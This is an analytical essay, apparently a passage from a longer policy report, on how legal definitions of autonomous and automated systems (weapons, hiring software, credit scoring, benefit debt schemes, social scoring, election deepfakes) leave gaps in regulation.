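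A bill before the U.S. Congress joins the verbs with "or", so a weapon counts as autonomous if it can identify, select or engage targets without further intervention. Fewer weapons fall outside this definition, but the phrase read alone could cover an ordinary guided missile, which engages its target unaided after launch. Sari doubts that the choice of "and" or "or" matters much. He writes that if people make every decision about which specific target to attack, the weapon is for practical purposes attacking a target they selected.

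### Software that recommends targets

Decision-support software recommends, scores or ranks while a person formally decides. Armies use it to suggest whom or what to attack, but neither the Pentagon's definition nor the Geneva one covers it.

The best-known case is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. An officer had to approve each strike, but one source described spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described its systems as tools that help analysts.

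If that account is right, Lavender would fall outside the Geneva definition for two reasons. It produces a list of names and is not part of a weapon, so there is no "functionally integrated" combination. A person also intervenes between the recommendation and the attack, and the definition sets no minimum for how long that person must spend or what they must check.

*How 'Epic Fury' Exposed International Humanitarian Law's Fatal Gap*, an opinion article in The Diplomatic Insight, raises the same question about a US military operation in which, according to Admiral Cooper, humans made the final decision on strikes. The article asks whether human approval amounts to real control when an algorithm has drawn on 150 intelligence sources in seconds and the target may soon be gone.

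### What governments agreed in November 2026

On 21 November 2026 the treaty's member states told the expert group to draw up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the US and Russia, among others, were able to block a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty because the conference works by consensus. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

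The expert group's drafts suggest what such rules might contain. The December 2025 text prohibits using an autonomous weapon if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Under the same text, the system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and states should test weapons, train operators and investigate incidents.

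In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed a later draft as a basis for negotiation but found two important omissions. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus, by contrast, may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

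Neither addition would affect software like Lavender, since both would apply only to weapons that meet the definition. The December text also asks states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. That clause does not apply to such software either, even though an officer who approves a long list of recommended targets seems especially prone to the bias.

### Is existing law enough?

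Drafters may have kept these definitions narrow because other law already applies when a person is supervising. Traffic law still treats the person at the wheel of a Level 2 car as the driver, who can lose her licence or be sued. NHTSA can act against a safety defect in any car, whatever its level of automation. The law of war applies to every weapon, and at the November conference Russia argued that it already governs autonomous ones.

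The law of war provides a good reason to treat full autonomy separately. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. As Sari explains for the Lieber Institute, an operator who selects a specific target can finish that check before launching the weapon. If the weapon selects its own target after launch, nobody can have fully checked the target beforehand, so existing rules fit this case less easily.

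But this defence assumes that the supervisor is paying attention. The NTSB has found that drivers using Level 2 systems can stop paying attention for extended periods, and that the professional safety drivers who monitor test vehicles can also become complacent and distracted. Because these findings come from crash investigations, they don't show how often drivers lose focus on trips that end safely.

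In 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require driver-monitoring systems in all new cars capable of Level 2. These systems would have to detect many short glances away from the road and distinguish a driver looking ahead from one looking at a phone held up in front of her. The NTSB also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing cars that keep drivers engaged, and blamed safety gaps on the lack of federal guidance. Traffic law can punish inattentive drivers, but it does little to make carmakers design systems that keep drivers' attention on the road.

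The evidence on military supervision is much weaker. It consists mostly of anonymous officers' accounts and commanders' assurances, which outsiders can rarely check. If officers did approve strikes after 20 seconds, they may have broken the existing duty under the law of war to verify targets, but it would take an investigation to establish what else they could feasibly have checked. Software for hiring and credit raises the same doubt about whether a person's approval means anything.

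On this evidence, existing law is better at assigning blame after supervision fails than at preventing the failure. Governments still need not stretch the word "autonomous" to cover every system with a person in charge. The Geneva text could treat target-recommendation software as a separate category and apply its duties on testing, training and automation bias to it, much as the federal crash order covers Level 2 cars as a separate category.

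## Decisions about people: tests of technique and of human involvement

Laws on automated decisions about people usually set two tests. The software must use a named kind of technique, such as machine learning, and it must replace or dominate a person's judgement. The law does not cover a system that fails either test. A points formula that a civil servant wrote by hand may fail the first test even if nobody checks its results. A neural network that ranks job applicants may fail the second because a recruiter makes the final choice.

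The test of human involvement resembles the one that keeps supervised driving outside the definition of an autonomous vehicle, but outsiders find it harder to apply. A carmaker builds the driver's role into the car, whereas each employer or bank decides privately how much attention its staff give a score.

### New York City's three situations

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or staff seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool in the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate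 violation.

The technique test covers software built with "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" if it produces a result such as a score, classification or recommendation. The human-involvement test is met only if the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

The Council did not define "substantially assist". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined the phrase in a rule adopted in April 2023. Under that rule, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, such as a recruiter's opinion.

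Suppose an employer ranks applicants by combining three marks out of 100: a résumé score from machine-learning software, an interviewer's mark and a skills-test mark. If the résumé score counts for 40% of the total, the interview for 35% and the test for 25%, the law applies to the software. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, the résumé score no longer has the largest weight, so the law does not apply.

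| Applicant | Résumé score | Interview | Skills test | Total at 40/35/25 (covered) | Total at 33/34/33 (not covered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 75 | 79.3 | 78.3 |
| B | 75 | 74 | 70 | 73.4 | 73.0 |
| C | 60 | 72 | 78 | 68.7 | 70.0 |
| D | 40 | 73 | 74 | 60.1 | 62.4 |

The applicants finish in the same order both times. With other marks a few might swap places, mainly those with close totals.

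Even at 33%, the résumé score mostly determines the ranking here, because the interviewer gave everyone nearly the same mark. A criterion's influence on a ranking depends on how much its marks vary as well as on its weight, which is the only factor in the city's rule. The résumé scores span 50 points, so they can shift a total by 16.5 points (0.33 × 50). The interview marks span four points and can shift it by about 1.4 (0.34 × 4).

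The employer could also let a second program mark the skills test. Software would then supply 66% of the total score, but the interview would still carry more weight than any other single criterion, so arguably the law would cover neither program.

Whether the law applies also depends on when the employer uses a score. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, explains that the law covers screening at any point in the hiring process. An employer that uses the résumé score to discard half the applicants before anyone reads their files is relying on the score alone at that stage, so it needs an audit. But the law does not cover software that searches a bank of résumés or picks people to invite to apply, because the rule defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job.

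The rule also does not match the Council's exemption. The Council exempted tools such as junk-mail filters, calculators and spreadsheets if they do not "automate, support, substantially assist or replace" a decision and do not materially affect people. A résumé score with a 33% weight supports a decision, so it would not qualify for the exemption. The law still does not cover it, because the department's reading of "substantially assist" leaves it out of the definition.

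Before the department adopted the rule, the research group Data & Society argued in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the draft defined the tools too narrowly, because the Council had meant to include all those that substantially assist human judgement. The department revised the draft in December 2022, after comments from employers, software developers and campaigners, and said its change to the definition ensured "greater focus". According to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment*, many comments on that second draft again concerned the narrowed definition.

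The Council had chosen broader wording, and officials who knew the objections narrowed it, so a vivid example is not the obvious cause of this gap. The officials may still have had one in mind, since two of their three situations describe software that decides alone or overrules people.

### Why missing audits prove little

Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), tested how the law worked in its first months. They asked 155 students to act as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

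Those numbers are consistent with mass disobedience but don't establish it. An employer for which no audit was found may not use such software, or may have decided that its recruiters rely on the software too little for the law to apply. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have commissioned an audit and kept it private to limit its legal risk, or posted it somewhere hard to find. The employer may also have sent its notices by email, where the students could not see them.

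Some of these employers would be breaking the law and others would not. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has failed to comply because they do not know whether the law applies to it. The students' results are consistent with very different rates of compliance. If all 391 employers used covered tools, 5% of them had visibly published an audit. If only 36 used them, half of those had. If only the 18 that published audits used them, every employer had complied.

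Under the law, employers hold the information that would settle whether they need an audit, and nobody has to check their answer. As Wright and colleagues point out, two employers could use identical software and have different legal duties because they give it different weight. An applicant to both would be protected by an audit at only one. The software's vendor knows how the tool works and who buys it, but has no duty to commission an audit. The city keeps no central register of audits.

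The published audits are also an unreliable guide to how fair hiring software is. Auditors must calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, the ratio is about 0.85. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Nearly all the audits Wright and colleagues read reported ratios above 0.8. Local Law 144 does not require an employer to fix a tool with a low ratio, but publishing one could invite a lawsuit under other laws. Employers with poor results therefore have reason to conclude that the law does not apply to them.

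Other searches found similarly few audits. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found results from five companies about two months after enforcement began in July 2023. By November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Not all of those companies hire in New York, and some employers may have no audits to publish because they stopped using the software. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some had begun to avoid such tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law.

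### The state's audit of the city

A regulator with the power to demand records could find out which employers use covered tools. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

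The department had also examined 32 companies and identified one problem, while the auditors identified at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 had already published audits. The department had found their names in publications from the American Civil Liberties Union and from Cornell University, where Wright and several of the other researchers worked. The comparison therefore shows that the department missed faults in published audits, but it does not cover employers that decided the law did not apply to them, since none were among the 32.

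DCWP told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It had also testified to the Council that it had not received a significant number of complaints. But applicants who don't know that software has scored them are unlikely to complain. The department also asks anyone who complains to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant whose employer sent no notice would have little chance of knowing.

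Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state auditors concluded that it had this power but rarely used it. The department accepted ten of their 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those for better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, the change most likely to reveal employers that had wrongly excluded themselves from the law.

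The 2023 definition remains in place. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers the year to June 2027, proposes no change to the hiring-tool rule. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Enforcement may become tougher under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before his department contacts them. More inspections would help catch employers that misjudge whether the rule covers them, but an employer could still lawfully use the 33% résumé score without an audit.

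### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, contains an even stricter test of human involvement. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In most of those cases the person can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

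In guidance issued before the regulation took effect, European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would have let a company avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". Under the guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their role had been much more than symbolic.

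The Court of Justice of the EU faced a different difficulty in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay loans, and sells them to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the banks made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

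If the Court had accepted this argument, neither company would have had to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA had the formula but said it made no decision. The bank made the decision, perhaps with an employee involved, but did not have the formula. The Court saw that this would leave a gap in protection and ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

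New York's rule depends on how much weight an employer gives a score, whereas the SCHUFA ruling focuses on what happens to people who score badly. In the hiring example, a court that followed the European approach could compare the outcomes for applicants with high and low résumé scores. If those with low scores almost never got the job, the software would arguably be making the decision, even if its score had a weight of 33%. That would extend the ruling, which concerned a score that one company passed to another.

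The European test still needs evidence that outsiders rarely have. A rejected borrower does not know how often the bank lends to others with the same score. The Court also set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A bank could change its practice enough to show that its staff sometimes depart from the score, but it would have to change some lending decisions to do so, while the New York employer only has to move a few percentage points from one criterion to another.

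### Robodebt and the test of technique

Article 22 applies only to automated processing but does not name a technique. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why that choice matters, since the government used simple arithmetic to claim money from hundreds of thousands of people.

Australian benefit recipients reported their income every two weeks, and their payments depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. From 2015 a government scheme compared these reports with tax office records. The records often gave only a total for the year, which the scheme divided evenly across the period of employment on record. If the result was higher than the income a person had reported, and the person could not explain the difference, the government demanded repayment.

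The arithmetic fails for anyone whose earnings vary. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops work and claims benefits for the other 13. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would therefore calculate that she had A$13,000 in undeclared income, A$1,000 for each fortnight on benefits.

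Before Robodebt, staff had used averaging, but they usually looked for payslips or contacted employers as well. Robodebt shifted that work to recipients, some of whom had to find records from years earlier. From 2016, an online system ran most of the process with little human review.

In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it from about 381,000 of them. In 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Robodebt was meant to save money, but by the Commission's figures it cost the government about A$971 million and saved A$406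 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

No part of this needed machine learning. The table shows how the scheme would fare under other laws on automated decisions if they applied to benefit debts.

| Wording | Does income averaging meet the test of technique? | Does the scheme meet the human test? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring rule | No. People chose the inputs and the formula, and the computer only applied them. | Yes, where officials relied on the result alone. |
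| Article 22 | Yes. Any automated processing of personal data is enough. | Yes, where no official carried out a meaningful review. |
| EU AI Act | Probably not. The system does not "infer" how to produce its output. | The definition requires only some degree of autonomy. |

Article 22 might not have stopped the scheme, because a government can authorise automated decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards. But it would have given people a basis for demanding that an official look at their case. The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decision-making in government, whether or not it uses AI, with business rules and algorithms open to independent experts.

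### Averaging under the EU's definition of AI

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Adaptation is optional, and almost any automated system has some autonomy, so whether a system is covered depends mostly on whether it infers. A recital adds that the definition should not cover systems based on rules that people alone have defined for carrying out operations automatically.

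The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude basic data processing from the definition of an AI system, along with the regression methods they name. Basic data processing means software that follows explicit instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling, such as a database sort or an ordinary spreadsheet. The guidelines also exclude very simple predictions, such as forecasting a share price from its historical average. Robodebt estimated each fortnight's income in much the same way, by dividing a total by the number of fortnights.

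The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or "reclaim" benefits, and Robodebt caused its harm by reclaiming benefits. But the list applies only to AI systems, so an authority that reclaims benefits by averaging would probably owe none of the Act's duties on data quality, record-keeping or human oversight.

The Act's definition would probably cover the model used in a Dutch benefits scandal, because that model inferred its own risk factors from past cases. The Dutch tax authority used it to pick out childcare-benefit claims for closer checks, and officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Much as in Australia, families faced demands for money they did not owe, from an authority that was hard to argue with.

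The exclusion has limits, because the guidelines are not binding and the Court of Justice could read "infers" more broadly. The Act also covers rule-based systems that reason from knowledge encoded by experts. An authority with a large benefits program could therefore struggle to tell whether its software is an expert system, which the Act covers, or merely executes rules, which would put it outside the Act. That distinction has little to do with how likely the program is to make a wrong demand.

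The Act is broader than New York's law on the human role. It lists software for filtering job applications as high-risk whether or not the software's output outweighs the recruiter's judgment. A provider can claim an exemption if its system does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only performs a narrow clerical task. But this exemption is not open to systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics. A machine-learning résumé score does this, so at a weight of 33% it would fall outside the New York law but still count as high-risk in the EU. A hand-written points formula would fall outside both laws.

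### Illinois and the video interview

Illinois built its first law on AI in hiring around one product. The Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since January 2020, applies to employers that ask applicants to record video interviews and use AI, a term the Act does not define, to analyse the recordings. Employers must tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and obtain their consent.

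When Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act in 2019, companies were selling software that they said could assess applicants from their facial expressions, words and tone of voice. The best-known vendor, HireVue, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. The law still applies to software that assesses what an applicant says on a recorded video, but not to the same analysis of a written answer or telephone call, or to software that ranks résumés when no video is involved.

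Employers were already using résumé-ranking software widely in 2019, so legislators could have covered it. They probably left it out because they were reacting to the alarming picture of a computer judging a face on camera, though they may simply have decided to start with one product.

An amendment that took effect in 2022 added a test of human involvement. Employers that rely "solely" on AI analysis of a video to decide who gets an in-person interview must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants they select and reject. An employer can avoid this duty by having a recruiter consider something else as well, and the state then doesn't get the data it would need to look for bias in that employer's results.

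A much broader Illinois law took effect in January 2026. It amended the state's Human Rights Act to prohibit employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on recruitment, hiring, promotion or dismissal, and to require them to give notice when they use AI for such decisions. The duty does not depend on video or on how far the AI replaces a recruiter. The law still contains a test of technique, because it defines AI, much as the EU does, as a system that "infers" how to generate its outputs.

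### Spreadsheets and ordinary staff tests

Employers have a reasonable objection to wider legal tests. A law that covers every calculation that influences a decision may apply to a manager's spreadsheet or a typing test, a complaint the city agency made about New York's earlier task force. Employers have used written tests for generations, and psychologists often use statistics to weight the questions. Auditing every such test independently each year would be expensive, and small employers might go back to choosing people by instinct.

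People who commented on the New York rule made versions of this argument. On the page for DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, Mike Fetzer supported the law but recommended striking "statistical modelling" and "data analytics" from it to keep it focused on AI and machine learning. Another commenter defended hiring software, describing the alternative as a person scanning a CV for ten seconds and deciding by gut feeling. He thought a score on an imperfect programming test was a better reason for rejection than a recruiter's whim.

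NYU Langone Health, a large hospital employer, wanted an exemption for healthcare. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one year, or about 29 for each, and said it needed data analytics to process them. It objected mainly to the ten-day notice, which it feared would delay hiring nurses. With that many applications, software that does the first sorting decides the outcome for most applicants, even if a manager makes every final choice.

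The department broadened its technique test instead of adopting the narrower one. Crowell & Moring's *New York City Issues Proposed Regulations* (2022) describes a first draft that covered only tools in which a computer helped to choose and weigh the inputs and then refined them, for example through cross-validation, which checks a model against data held back from its training. Fetzer had suggested spelling out the refinement condition in more detail, but the final rule drops it. Perkins Coie's *New York City Adopts Final Rules* (2023) notes that this change expanded the range of technology the law could cover. A computer must still at least partly identify the inputs and their relative importance. The law therefore does not cover a typing test with a fixed pass mark, but it may cover a personality test whose weights came from a statistical model.

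The worry about spreadsheets is strongest when a law covers AI in general. Local Law 144 applies only to screening for jobs and promotions, so a payroll spreadsheet would stay outside it even if the Council removed the technique test. The rule also excludes software that only translates or transcribes text. Removing the test would bring in spreadsheets and formulas that rank applicants, and some of those can discriminate. If a manager's formula deducts five points for each year out of work, it will tend to lower the ranking of women who took time off to raise children. A machine-learning tool that learned the same deduction from past hiring decisions would do the same harm, but only that tool could need an audit under the New York rule.

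American employers have also worked under a much wider definition. The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, issued in 1978, applied to any measure or procedure that an employer used as a basis for an employment decision, including interviews, application forms and paper tests. The 0.8 threshold comes from these guidelines, and New York's department modelled its audit calculations on them. The guidelines were workable partly because they required less of most employers than a yearly outside audit would. Employers had to keep records of whom they selected, with simpler requirements for those with no more than 100 employees, and generally had to justify a procedure only if the records showed a marked difference between groups. If New York does not cover every system by default, it could use the same arrangement for résumé scores and hand-written formulas, and require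 the independent audit only for tools whose results show such a difference.

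## Bans on iconic misuse: social scoring, election deepfakes and bots

In 1997 a candidate for the Illinois legislature put out a brochure in which he had pasted his face over someone else's, so that he appeared to have taken part in a bill-signing ceremony. The next year, California responded with a law requiring a disclaimer on campaign pictures that superimposed a candidate on a picture of another person, or another person on a picture of a candidate. The brochure was objectionable because it deceived voters, but the law covered only the method it had used, so it did not apply to a doctored recording. Legislators left the law unchanged for more than 20 years, according to the California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting's bill analysis, *AB 730* (2019).

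Bans on a famous misuse are prone to missing the systems in use. Anyone who breaks a ban may face a fine or prison, so drafters have to describe the forbidden conduct precisely, and the famous case gives them a ready description.

### Social scoring

The EU AI Act bans a short list of practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. One is social scoring, which many people associate with China. In the popular account, the Chinese government gives every citizen a score that falls for jaywalking and rises for good deeds.

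Vincent Brussee, writing in 2022 for MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found that the country's social credit system has no nationwide score for citizens. Separate agencies keep records and blacklists, many of them about whether companies obey regulations. Courts also list people who fail to pay what a judgment requires, and those people can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Some cities have tried points schemes for residents, mostly with modest rewards.

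The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break the EU ban into three conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics.
- The score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment that is either unjustified or disproportionate, or that happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

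Much of China's actual social credit system would probably fall outside the ban on social scoring. Barring someone from flying because of an unpaid debt does punish them in an unrelated context, but a court adds their name to the blacklist because of a judgment, and no AI system needs to evaluate anyone. Ratings of companies are also generally outside the ban, unless they add up individual people's scores.

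The 2021 draft was narrower, covering only "trustworthiness" scores used by public authorities or on their behalf. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, saw no clear reason to leave out private companies, since losing access to delivery, telecommunications or transport can hurt people as badly as losing a state service. They also expected vendors to blame their customers for bad outcomes, and customers to insist that the score had not fully determined them.

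Legislators then removed the word "trustworthiness" and the limit to public authorities. On the second complaint, the Commission's guidelines say a score need not be the only cause of the bad treatment, as long as it plays "a sufficiently important role".

The ban on social scoring covers some ordinary public agencies and companies. In the Commission's examples, a tax authority breaks the ban by using people's social habits to choose whose returns to inspect, and a welfare agency breaks it by using a spouse's nationality or an internet connection to estimate fraud risk. An insurer may not use unrelated spending data from a bank to set life insurance premiums. Being singled out for an extra inspection counts as unfavourable treatment, even if the person loses no money. One example closely follows the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal.

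So a ban written around a dystopian example also covers much more familiar systems, though its reach in practice is less certain. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and their examples depend heavily on the data being irrelevant. A welfare agency could continue scoring people if it stopped using data on internet connections and relied on income and past claims. The Commission also treats compliance with a national law that specifies the relevant data as a sign that scoring is legitimate, although that law must respect EU law. An authority that used simple arithmetic, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, would probably escape the ban because it would not be using an AI system.

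### Subliminal manipulation

In briefings on the draft Act, the Commission illustrated the ban on manipulation with an inaudible sound that pushes truck drivers to stay at the wheel too long, and a talking doll that encourages a child to try dangerous challenges. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought these examples "border on the fantastical".

The draft prohibited "subliminal techniques" used "in order to" distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Each phrase fits the truck driver. He can't hear the sound, somebody chose it to keep him driving, and he may crash. Most complaints about manipulative software involve different situations. For example, a recommendation system may wear down a teenager over months without any single event counting as harm, and its developer can truthfully deny intending that effect. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2*, another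 analysis of the draft, also judged that the ban covered "a very rare and narrow set of practices".

The final text is wider in most respects. It adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to subliminal ones, applies if distorting behaviour is either the objective or the effect, and covers financial harm. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. But the harm must now be "significant", a threshold absent from EU consumer law.

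Suppose a shop's software secretly reads customers' emotions and offers each a higher price when they are most likely to pay it. The guidelines describe this as manipulation. If a million customers each overpay by €20, they lose €20 million in total. The Commission accepts that the number of people affected matters, but it also expects the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". A €20 loss probably doesn't meet that standard, though consumer law may still apply to the shop.

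### Two election laws and a count of deepfakes

In May 2019 someone using only ordinary editing software slowed down a recording of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed to slur her words. California legislators were worried at the time about deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images of real people, usually made with AI. The clip was an example of what they feared, according to Government Technology's *California Considers Deepfake Ban for Election Integrity*.

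That autumn California replaced its 1998 law with AB 730. The new law barred anyone from distributing a deceptive image, video or audio recording of a candidate within 60 days of an election if they acted with "actual malice" and intended to damage the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. It exempted satire and anything labeled as manipulated. Because the law did not mention AI, it also covered edits like the Pelosi clip.

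The law did keep one feature of that slowed recording, the existence of an original. Its test was whether a reasonable person would get a fundamentally different impression from "the unaltered, original version", and a video generated from a written request has no such version. Few people could make such videos in 2019, so later technology is the main cause of this gap.

The Texas Legislature chose a narrower definition the same year, making it a crime to create a "deep fake video" and cause its publication within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. An earlier draft covered only video "created with artificial intelligence". Legislators dropped that condition but kept the limit to video, so the law doesn't cover a cloned voice on the telephone. It also doesn't cover a person who spreads a fake that somebody else made.

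Few deepfakes in 2019 had anything to do with elections. In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) counted 14,678 deepfake videos online that summer for Deeptrace, a company that sold detection software. Pornography sites hosted 14,056 of them, or 96%. Everyone shown in the pornographic videos they analysed was a woman, and nearly all were actresses or musicians. On the leading YouTube deepfake channels, 12% of the people shown were politicians. If the same share of the 622 videos hosted elsewhere showed a politician, that would be about 75 videos, or 0.5% of the total.

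The 96% figure needs some care because the researchers looked for sites and channels that openly called their videos deepfakes. That search was bound to miss some political fakes meant to pass as real. But the political cases in the report do not suggest that it missed many. In Gabon and Malaysia, politicians dismissed videos as deepfakes, but experts found no sign that anyone had manipulated either video.

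Legislators saw more than the election threat. California passed a law on sexual deepfakes alongside its election law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two New California Laws Tackle Deepfake Videos in Politics and Porn* (2019) describes. That law let people sue those who created and shared such material, and labelling it as fake was no defence. A label can stop a voter from being fooled, but a woman whose face appears in a pornographic video is harmed even if every viewer knows it is fake. Texas, by contrast, did not make sexual deepfakes a crime until 2023.

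### What campaigns do with AI

The best-known review of election deepfakes, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, covers 2024. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a worldwide database kept by the magazine WIRED. Half of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters.

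For the other 39, the two researchers estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cited the News Literacy Project, which found that misleading content made without AI appeared seven times as often in the 2024 US election as AI-generated content.

Cheap fakes can still do harm, and journalists compiling a database are likely to miss fakes that nobody exposed. AI can also be much cheaper than a few hundred dollars. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a magician said it took him 20 minutes and $1 to clone President Biden's voice for a phone call telling people in New Hampshire not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission could still fine the consultant behind the calls $6 million under its existing powers, without a deepfake law.

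The 2024 cases are a useful test of the two 2019 laws. The table is based on the assumption that the person who made each item published it without a label, and with the intent the laws require, a week before an election in which the politician was standing.

| Item | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| Speech by Kamala Harris, slowed so that she seems to slur | Probably covered | Covered |
| Speech by Rahul Gandhi, cut so that he predicts his opponent's victory | Probably covered | Covered |
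| Cloned voice of Joe Biden in a phone call | Not covered, because it is audio | Unclear, because there is no original recording |
| AI images of Taylor Swift fans in pro-Trump T-shirts | Not covered, because they are still images | Not covered, because they show no candidate |
| Video of an actor who falsely accuses Harris of a hit-and-run | Probably not covered | Not covered, because it is not a recording of Harris |

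Both laws work best against the archetypal deepfake, an altered video of a politician speaking, and less well against false evidence about a politician, which voters may find just as persuasive.

Neither law would cover an ad about policing that shows an invented street crime with no real people in it, though the ad might well mislead voters about crime. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, partly to limit legal and reputational risk. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Shapanka warned campaigns about outdated rules "written for other problems".

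### Sexual images and the Grok scandal

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, was the first major US federal law on sexual deepfakes. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of people online without their consent, whether the images are real or "digital forgeries". Platforms of any size that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The definition of a forgery covers images made with AI or "any other computer-generated or technological means", so an image made by hand in Photoshop counts.

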